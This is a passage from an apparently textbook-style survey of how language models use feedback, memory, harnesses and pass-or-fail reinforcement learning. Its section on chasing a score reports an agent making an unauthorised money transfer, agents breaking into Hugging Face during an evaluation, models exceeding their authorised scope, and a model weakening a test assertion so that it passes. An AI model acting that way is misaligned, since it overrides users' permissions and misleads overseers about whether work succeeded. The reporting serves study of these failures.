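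*Aviary* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2024) defines such an environment formally. The environment has a state, such as the files on a computer and the versions of its software. Each action can change the state, but the model receives only an observation, such as the message a command prints. As in the loop of tool calls, the model samples its next action with the earlier actions and observations in its context.

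When a system draws N candidates and keeps the best, all N come from the same distribution, and drawing more explores that distribution further. Another round of interaction, however, changes the distribution for the next action.

Actions can also have lasting effects. Repeated sampling requires every attempt to start from the same point, but a deleted file stays deleted unless someone resets the environment. Pass@k also does not count the rounds within each attempt, so a full measure for agents has to count both attempts and rounds.

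The feedback is useful only if the model acts on it well. In the number game, the model has to come up with the halving strategy itself, because the feedback doesn't include it.

### Repairing code or starting again

Programming is a convenient test of feedback because a computer can easily run each attempt and return any errors. But comparing a model's score before and after repair is misleading. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that resampling, format correction and extra computation all inflate the apparent gain from feedback. A fair control gives the model the same number of new attempts without feedback.

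Verma (2026) ran this control in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, using 378 short Python problems and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model made one attempt per problem and then up to eight retries, stopping when a program passed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| What the model saw before each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Only the original problem | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
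| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, retrying with test output seems to add 12 points over no retry, but it scores 6 points lower than fresh attempts. For the 7B model, the differences among the four kinds of retry are too small to distinguish from chance. Fresh attempts used the fewest output tokens at every model size.

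Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a tendency to make small edits to the failed program instead of trying another approach. Between 33% and 68% of the retries with the failed program in the prompt produced nearly the same program again, compared with 2% to 14% of the fresh attempts. Adding two solved examples of other problems had no measurable effect, so longer prompts alone don't seem to be the cause. Two DeepSeek-Coder models also did worse when the prompt included their failed programs. Across six configurations, the loss was larger when the model's first attempts were worse.

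*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) distinguished the effect of showing a model a failed program from the effect of giving it facts about the failure. The experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 cases in which none of eight earlier samples had passed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four new programs per case, and a solution also had to pass tests that the model had not seen. Showing the failed program alone led to 8 solutions, and adding generic bullet points led to 11. With facts from running the program, the number rose to 26, the same as with fresh sampling.

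So the facts made up for the harm done by showing the failed code, but the two together were no better than starting again. Verma, by contrast, found no clear benefit from showing test output rather than just reporting the failure. İşcan's result is also fragile, because generic text did better than facts in a small separate sample. Both are single-author studies of small models, which are probably worse at using feedback than large ones.

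Larger models do benefit in some settings. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first wrote a program and tried to repair it up to five times using error messages. If the program still failed because of a wrong result, the model got six new attempts, either without feedback or with a trace. A trace is a copy of the program that shows, beside the lines, the values its variables took during a failed test.

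On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, fresh sampling solved 227 of 1,014 such problems (22.4%) and tracing solved 299 (29.5%). The gap grew with model size. The 7B model solved 26% without feedback and 29% with it, while the 72B model solved 16% without it and 27% with it. A capable model that has failed repeatedly may keep writing the same wrong program unless something new enters its context. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fresh sampling solved 29 of 449 and tracing solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn ran each setting only once.

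Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, also found that stronger models gained more from repair. On the 164 HumanEval problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% with up to four rounds of repair and 79.9% with five independent samples. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with independent samples, and repair used less than half the tokens. But the repair runs used a temperature of 0 and the independent samples 0.8, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. The 70B model also solved only four more problems with repair than with independent samples.

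### Which feedback helps

A message that identifies a fault tends to be more useful than one that reports only a wrong result. Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the message gives the undefined name, and about 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of failures where the program ran and returned the wrong answer. This may be partly because name errors are easier to fix regardless of the message. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports the same pattern for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and also reports that repair made results worse overall unless the loop used early stopping.

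The expected output of a failed test shows what the program should do. A trace follows entirely from the program and the input, so it adds no such information. A model that has the program and the input could work out the trace itself, but it would often make a mistake. The trace saves the model a computation it does unreliably, as the Python interpreter does in the previous section.

Even an accurate trace may not help when the approach is wrong. Some LiveCodeBench tests are public, so the models could see the input, the expected output and the trace. With a trace, the models passed all the public tests on 28.5% of the problems, compared with 27.8% with ordinary error messages. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that the remaining failures usually come from a wrong algorithm or a misread problem rather than a coding slip, but they did not classify the causes.

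Showing more traces did not help. On BigCodeBench, the model solved 261 problems when it saw the trace of every failed test, compared with 299 when it saw only one. The models also mentioned the traces less often when they had several, perhaps because the relevant values were harder to find. Showing one trace reduced the share of retries that returned exactly the same program from 28% to 8%, though many of the new programs were still wrong.

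When a test is hidden, the feedback may be only that it failed, which gives the model almost no information. Adnan and Kuhn calculate that if 1,000 edits are equally likely to be the right repair, trying one and failing reduces the uncertainty by about 0.0014 bits, out of the 10 needed to identify the repair. They recommend drawing fresh samples in this situation.

People can diagnose faults that the model misses. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2024), Olausson and colleagues asked programmers to explain the faults in 40 incorrect programs that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 33% of the time with its own explanations and 53% with the human ones. A person who understands the task can say which part of it the program got wrong, while an error message only shows where the program stopped or what it returned. The result comes from one older model, and stronger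 models may need less help diagnosing faults.

### Carrying lessons from one attempt to the next

Feedback in the context is lost when the attempt ends, unless the harness saves some of it as memory, which is text it stores and inserts into later prompts. Reflexion (2023) had a model write a short comment on each failed attempt and read it before the next one. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from the same year, saved programs that had worked and retrieved them when a new task looked similar. Verma notes that Reflexion's evaluation used baselines that did not retry, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from the extra attempts.

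Later methods carry lessons over to different problems, where extra attempts at the same problem can't explain the gain. Training-Free GRPO, which researchers at Tencent published in 2025, builds a list of written advice. Its name refers to the reinforcement learning algorithm it imitates, but the weights stay fixed. The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with a Python interpreter and 100 mathematics problems with known answers:

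1. The model makes five attempts at each problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key.
3. For problems with both right and wrong attempts, the model summarises the attempts and writes down what set the successful ones apart.
4. The model compares the new lessons with the existing list and adds, changes or deletes entries.
5. The updated list goes into the prompt, and the process repeats, for three passes in all.

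The researchers then tested the finished list on two AIME competitions, averaging over 32 runs. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the full method and for versions without some of its parts.

| Text added to the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Advice the model wrote without attempting the problems | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Lessons from attempts, without the answer key | 80.7 | 68.9 |
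| Lessons from one attempt per problem, with the answer key | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Lessons from five attempts per problem, with the answer key | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Advice from the model alone had no benefit, and lessons written without the answer key added at most one point. Most of the gain required both the key and several attempts to compare. The answer key therefore helped select attempts and also determined what the model wrote in its lessons. The gain of 5.4 points on AIME 2025 equals fewer than two of its 30 problems. The experiment doesn't show that the lessons made new problems solvable, because a model with an average accuracy of 68% may already solve nearly all the problems in a few hundred attempts.

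Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, is a 2025 method that keeps a long collection of advice in separate numbered entries. The model attempts a task in one call, extracts lessons from the result in a second, and proposes new entries in a third. Ordinary software then merges these entries into the collection. On AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code for simulated apps, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without the collection and 59.4% with it. When the model had no correct solutions to learn from, it still reached 57.2%, because AppWorld returned errors and results. A simpler version, without the step that extracts lessons or repeated passes over the training tasks, scored 55.1%, so it achieved most of the gain.

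The same method was less reliable where the environment gave no such reactions. On FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% with no memory. When ACE updated the memory during the test, the score rose to 76.7% with access to the correct answer after each question and fell to 67.3% without it. Like self-review, writing lessons down did not help when nothing outside the model showed which answers were right.

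Records of failed attempts can help a model with later tasks. ReasoningBank, a 2025 method from researchers at Google and several universities, stores short strategies and retrieves the ones most relevant to a new task. Of 187 tasks on a simulated shopping site, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with strategies from successful attempts, and 49.7% when the memory also drew on failures. The model itself judged which attempts had succeeded, but it could use the site's responses to do so.

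A larger memory can also make the right lesson harder to use. In the same setting, success fell from 49.7% with strategies from one past attempt to 44.4% with strategies from four. Verma found no effect from adding two of a model's past solutions to a new programming problem, whether chosen at random or by similarity. The problems were short and varied, so an old solution may have contained little that applied to the new one, whereas a lesson about how a website works applies to every task on that site.

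GEPA, also from 2025, evolves the instructions in a prompt. A model reads the records of several attempts along with any error messages or comments, then proposes a new version of the instructions. The software keeps each version that does best on at least one example, so a prompt that solves an unusual case survives even if its average score is low. The paper reports better average results than training with GRPO, using up to 35 times fewer attempts. One reason may be that an error message can convey much more than a numerical reward. Developers can also use written feedback to change the weights, but GEPA changes only the prompt.

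### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A harness affects results even when it adds no advice, because it determines how much of an interaction the model can still read. The effect can be large on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100% requires completing every level in no more actions than that baseline.

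ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compress the earlier part of the conversation when it grows too long (compaction). The table gives scores in per cent at different reasoning-effort settings.

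| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the small differences within the right-hand column may well be due to chance. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the Provider Adapter.

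OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model could lose what it had learned early in a game.

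With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and did not report a separate score for each change. Astra gained 61 points from the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. This suggests that the way the harness handled the rest of the history probably mattered a great deal for Astra.

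Neither harness told Astra the rules of the games. Both connected it to environments that supplied everything needed to solve them, and the Provider Adapter mainly kept more of what Astra had already seen and worked out. In that sense, Astra's higher score with the Provider Adapter reflects an ability already in the weights, which the Standard harness kept it from using fully. But the weights alone did not produce either score, since even the Standard harness stores notes. Without any record of earlier moves, a model would treat every frame as the first.

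A score therefore describes a model with a particular harness and settings. ARC Prize regards the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies and holds that a future general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter result is a better guide to what users can expect from products with the same features. Mixing the two leads to false comparisons. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on the Standard harness is 62.7%.

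Other harnesses include more human guidance. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues instruct a model to write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% in the official one. ARC Prize has not verified the higher score. The method also reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better score, which gives an advantage over a single run but is unlikely to explain such a large gain on its own.

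A harness can also contain knowledge of a specific game. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the high score came from the strategy that people had designed. Checking what information about the game the harness contained at the start helps show how far a result reflects the model. A hand-written strategy may include most of the solution, unlike a general way of saving notes, which contains nothing about the game.

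### Chasing a score and storing mistakes

Feedback can make a fixed model better at a task and worse in other ways. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes how a model can cause harmful side effects while pursuing a score. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote social network posts to increase engagement, with its earlier posts and their results in the context. The posts became more engaging, as judged by another model, but also more toxic. Nobody had asked for toxic posts, but the loop rewarded engagement and did not penalize harm.

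Pan and colleagues also describe how feedback can change an agent's actions rather than its wording. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bank returns an error because the account holds too little money. The agent may then transfer money from another account without permission. The error message is accurate and helps the agent complete the payment, but it also leads the agent to make a transfer it would have had no reason to make if the first payment had gone through. A test that stops after one action would miss this problem, so Pan and colleagues recommend testing over more rounds and with unexpected errors.

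Iteration can also weaken the check. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes a "self-repair trap" from research on software tests. A model that repeatedly repairs a failing test may settle on an assertion that is easier to satisfy. The repaired test then passes but may no longer detect the fault it was meant to catch. This is more serious than a failed repair because later attempts may rely on the weakened test as if it were an outside check.

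More capable agents can pursue a score by riskier means. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. The report does not establish that feedback in the context caused this behaviour, which may also have come from training.

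OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The difference suggests that developers can reduce this tendency. But one test, designed by the company that makes the model, is limited evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere.

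A mistake saved to memory can affect many later tasks. If each stored lesson independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a prompt with 40 lessons has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong lesson. If the model follows that lesson and saves the result as another success, the memory appears to hold two pieces of evidence for the same mistake. Xiong and colleagues observed this kind of spread in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). Agents tended to repeat what they had done in similar stored cases, including the errors. Adding cases selectively and deleting unhelpful ones improved results by about 10 points on average over storing everything.

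Summarising a memory can also destroy correct lessons. The ACE paper describes an agent that rewrote its entire memory after each task on AppWorld. At one point the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. ACE avoids such sudden losses by changing individual entries and leaving the rest intact, though this also preserves wrong entries until feedback exposes them.

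## Training on pass-or-fail rewards

If a model's weights are fixed, what it gains from a test result or an error message lasts only while that text stays in its context or memory. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes the gain last by changing the weights. The model attempts many problems, a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make accepted attempts more likely. This usually raises first-attempt accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that it practically never solved before, and several have found that the model can no longer solve some problems it could solve before training.

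### One GRPO update

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and most of the experiments below use it or a close variant. For one problem, an update works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses, for example 16.
2. The verifier gives each response a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each response its advantage, A = (r − mean) / spread.
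4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.

To keep a single update from going too far, the algorithm compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. If ρ is the ratio of the two, it maximises

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

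where the clip function keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is often 0.2. Once a token in a good response has become 20% more likely, the formula gives no reason to raise it further. Many versions also penalise the model for moving away from a reference copy.

The advantages depend only on how many responses in the group succeed.

| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
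|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none present |

A single success among the 16 responses gets a large weight. But if all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem's rewards contribute nothing to the update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops these groups.

If the model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 1.6%, so the problem has to come up about 63 times on average before the model gets any reward for it. The problem may become easier in the meantime, because the model uses the same weights for all problems and an update for one raises or lowers its success rates on others.

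### Base models overtake at large k

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their main mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and the MATH training set. On all six tests, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative science questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points, or about 24 questions, with 128 attempts per question.

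Coding showed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation there because a program has to pass a whole set of unit tests. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7B model on 2,000 Olympiad-level problems. Its first-attempt accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell steadily. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, and a penalty for diverging from the reference model made pass@128 much worse.

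Part of the loss could come from less varied sampling, since training usually concentrates a model's probability on fewer tokens. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's improved pass@k a little but left it below the base model's. Wu and colleagues later found that, after DAPO training, a 32B model was less certain about individual tokens on average, yet its final answers were much more alike. A higher temperature may therefore produce new wording but no new answers.

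The claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models also rests on a perplexity analysis. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's tokens. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from a base model and from its trained version. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses.

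Two problems are too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide rare but decisive steps. If the base model gives five tokens in a 1,000-token response a probability of one in 1,000 each, the response's perplexity is only about 3.5% higher than if those tokens had been certain, but the response is 10^15 times less likely. Its perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would practically never write the response.

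### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues sampled thousands of responses per problem from several models before and after training, and counted the problems that became solvable or stopped being solvable. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which NVIDIA trained from a small reasoning model for an unusually long time, gained 48 problems and lost 175. The table gives the counts for this model and five others.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
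|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The difference between 48 and 175 is too large to be due to chance, but the small differences between gains and losses for Phi-4 and OLMo-2 could be. The OLMo-2 comparison used only 256 samples per problem, while the others used at least 1,024.

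These totals leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles where the results varied much more. The next table shows pass@k in per cent on five of the puzzles for an earlier ProRL checkpoint and its base model.

| Puzzle | Base, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1 | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12.0 | 96.0 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
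| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Boxnet (moving boxes) | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 |
| Leg counting | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 |

On the first two puzzles, training made rare successes common. On Boxnet, ProRL needed about 500 attempts to match the base model's result with 16,384, and it was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. On leg counting, ProRL reached 30% with two attempts and was still at 30% after 1,024. The base model was far less reliable, but it kept finding new solutions with more attempts.

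An early version of *The Invisible Leash*, as Lin and Xu cite it, contained a support preservation theorem, which stated that RLVR cannot give a positive probability to a correct response whose base-model probability is exactly zero. The current version measures solvable sets instead. Because a softmax never returns zero, the theorem rules out no responses for a model sampled without truncation. Replacing "zero" with "below a small threshold" makes the statement cover real cases but also makes it false, since training can raise a response's probability above the threshold.

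In the current version, however, Wu and colleagues prove that expected pass@k cannot fall for any k under the idealised reward training described at the start, in which every correct response to a problem becomes more likely by the same factor. The losses they measured must therefore come from something the idealised training leaves out, such as the limited number of samples or the weights that all problems share.

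### How training loses solutions

Both of these play a part in the explanation that Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, propose. For a small learning rate η, a training step on response y to problem x changes the log-probability of another response y′ to another problem x′ by approximately

η · K · A(x, y),

where A is the advantage and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. If K is negative, rewarding y makes y′ less likely. When y′ is correct, Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

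Researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked the probability of correct responses that the base models had written. These responses became less likely as training went on, and larger drops in their probability were correlated with larger drops in pass@128, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. The measure is also imperfect, because a model that merely learns to word its solutions differently will give its old solutions a lower probability too.

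The other part of the explanation is that the algorithm learns only from responses the current model writes, so a common solution gets more reinforcement than a rare one. Suppose a model gives one correct answer to a problem with 10% probability and another with 1%. Under a basic policy-gradient update, the logit of the common answer rises ten times as fast on average. The rare answer may gain probability at first, but it falls further behind and eventually loses probability to the common one. In the idealised version, the ratio between them would stay at ten to one.

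Nguyen and colleagues observed such a shift between two styles of solution. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes write code as part of their reasoning and sometimes reason in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the model gradually stopped writing code. On Minerva, where code had been more accurate, the model's coverage fell.

At the largest sampling budgets, GRPO scored below the base model in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 and Llama on Minerva. Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems where the model's most likely response was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the base model's responses. This method beat the base model in 9 of the 12 combinations, and its first-attempt accuracy stayed close to GRPO's. The shrinkage therefore depends on the choice of problems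 and penalties, and is not an inevitable result of pass-or-fail rewards.

### Solutions the model no longer starts

A model could lose a solution because it can no longer carry out the steps or because it no longer starts the right way. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these causes using Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, solutions include 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so they could measure the share a model found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and drew 320 samples for each of 150 puzzles. The table gives the results as percentages.

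| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| Step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| Step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| Step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

Zhou and Li count losses from step 50 rather than from the base model, because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format. The share of solutions found fell by two thirds after step 50, but the final model still solved more puzzles than the base model. The same training run therefore counts as expansion or shrinkage depending on which checkpoint is the baseline, and much of the early gain may come from better formatting.

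They then measured how the probabilities of valid solutions changed during training. Tokens up to the first arithmetic operator became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely, so the model had mostly stopped starting these solutions.

The final model could still finish many solutions that it rarely or never started on its own. Without help, it completed a solution with a chosen opening in 1.8% of attempts. This rose to 21.2% when the prompt supplied just the first number and operator, such as "4 ×". At step 50, the rate with the same kind of help was only 11.3%, so the model had become better at carrying out the calculation. For 28 openings that the final model never used in 320 unaided attempts, it completed 52.9% once they were supplied.

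The opening is a hint, because a solver chose it from those that lead to a solution, but it is short for the size of its effect. A prompt asking the model for a different method raised the share of solutions found by only 1.4 points. Mixing some of the step-50 weights back into the later layers raised the share from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering accuracy. This suggests that many lost solutions remain in the weights and that the right prompt or a small weight change can recover some of them.

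Solutions to longer problems are harder to recover. Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that the base model had used but the trained one had not. The models then reached correct answers in 85% of attempts on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. These solutions still need hundreds of tokens after the first step, so mistakes in carrying them out matter more than in Countdown.

### Evidence for new abilities

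*ProRL* (2025) argues that short training runs on familiar kinds of problem hide what RLVR can do. The researchers trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with the current model so that training could continue. They report higher pass@k than the base model on many tasks, including some where the base model failed at every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the base model had been weakest.

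One of the ProRL paper's main examples is Boxnet, a task not used in training, which it reports the base model could not solve at all. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the base model solved 2.4% of the puzzles with one attempt and 34.5% with 16,384. Those tests used clearer format instructions and accepted more ways of writing an answer, because the base model often gave answers that the standard checker could not read. Some of ProRL's advantage in the original tests may therefore have come from formatting. ProRL still led in the later tests, with these corrections and many more attempts, which is better evidence that it gained more than better formatting.

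Zebra puzzles are another example. In these logic puzzles, clues determine which house each person lives in, what they drink and so on. With five houses and five attributes, there are about 25 billion possible arrangements, so a random guess will almost never be right. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on six kinds of reasoning and found that the trained models kept their lead over the base models on these puzzles as k grew. They attribute such gains to the tasks being rarer in pretraining data than competition mathematics. A base model has seen few such tasks, so training has more to improve.

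For both ProRL and the Zebra puzzles, nobody knows exactly what the base model had learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that transform strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. They first taught a model what each function does, then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for correctly applying one function to the result of another. The model could then handle deeper nesting than it had practised. Neither rewards for single functions nor supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same nested problems had this effect.

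The ability to chain these familiar functions reliably was new in the sense that it was a new whole built from known parts. Greater reliability at each step can produce such an ability. In the earlier ten-step example, where the model gets each step right half the time, a group of 16 attempts almost never contains a success. With three-step problems, the model succeeds 12.5% of the time, and 88% of groups contain a success. If training on these shorter problems raises reliability to 90% per step, and the improvement carries over to ten-step problems, the model solves 35% of them without ever having been rewarded for one.

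In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew which operations, problem lengths and settings each model's pretraining data included. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Problems the model already solved added little coverage, and problems far beyond its ability produced too few successes to learn from. The model could carry a skill over to a new setting, such as the same arithmetic in a different kind of story, only if its pretraining had included at least a little of that setting.

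Mid-training is a stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses more focused material. With the same total computation, models that had both mid-training and reinforcement learning did better than those that had reinforcement learning alone. So in a study that begins with a finished "base model", results that seem to show what rewards can or cannot do may depend on mid-training. The main weakness of both artificial experiments is that their problems are far more regular than real mathematics or programming.

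### When rewards can teach a composition

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse the same question mathematically. In their model, each step of reasoning is a choice among operations that the model can already perform, and the verifier checks only the final result. For each operation at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

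P(success | the model chooses the operation) / P(success | it chooses another).

The expected update makes the operation more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the correct operations have a clear enough advantage, training finds the full solution after a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. If a partly correct solution is no more likely to pass than a wrong one, training can take exponentially many updates.

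The ratio depends on the base model as well as the problem, because an operation is useful only if the model tends to follow it with the right later steps. Suppose a problem takes two steps. Two right choices always pass, two wrong choices pass 80% of the time because the errors often cancel, and one of each never passes. If the model makes the right choice 60% of the time at each step, a right choice at either step leads to success 60% of the time and a wrong one 32% of the time. The ratio is 1.9, and training moves the model towards the correct solution. If the model makes the right choice only 30% of the time, a right choice leads to success 30% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time. The ratio is then 0.54, and training moves the model towards making both wrong choices.

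In the second case, the model found the correct solution in 9% of its attempts before training, which is more than enough to put the problem in its solvable set. Training would still replace that solution with a method that works 80% of the time. A good pass@k before training therefore doesn't guarantee that rewards will reinforce the right reasoning.

Barzilai and colleagues assume that the model keeps sampling until it finds a success, but in practice GRPO moves on after one group of samples. A solution with a one-in-a-million probability would take a million attempts on average to find. They also take the individual operations as given, so their theory describes how a model might learn to combine skills, not how it might acquire them.

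A related experiment with supervised fine-tuning supports the idea that problems at the edge of a model's ability are the most useful. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, trained models on their own verified answers to logic questions. Training Llama-3.1-8B on answers to questions it already got right on its first try raised its accuracy on LogiQA 2.0 from 50.3% to 55.8%. Training it instead on the same number of answers to questions it had first got wrong, but solved within eight further samples, raised its accuracy to 62.6%.

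Most of that benefit came from questions that the first few samples solved. Questions that needed a deeper search added no net gain. Training on the given answers to questions the search never solved lowered accuracy. But the tests are multiple choice with four options, so eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. Some questions were probably solved by lucky guesses, and this may be more common among questions that took many samples.

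### Rewards that carry no information

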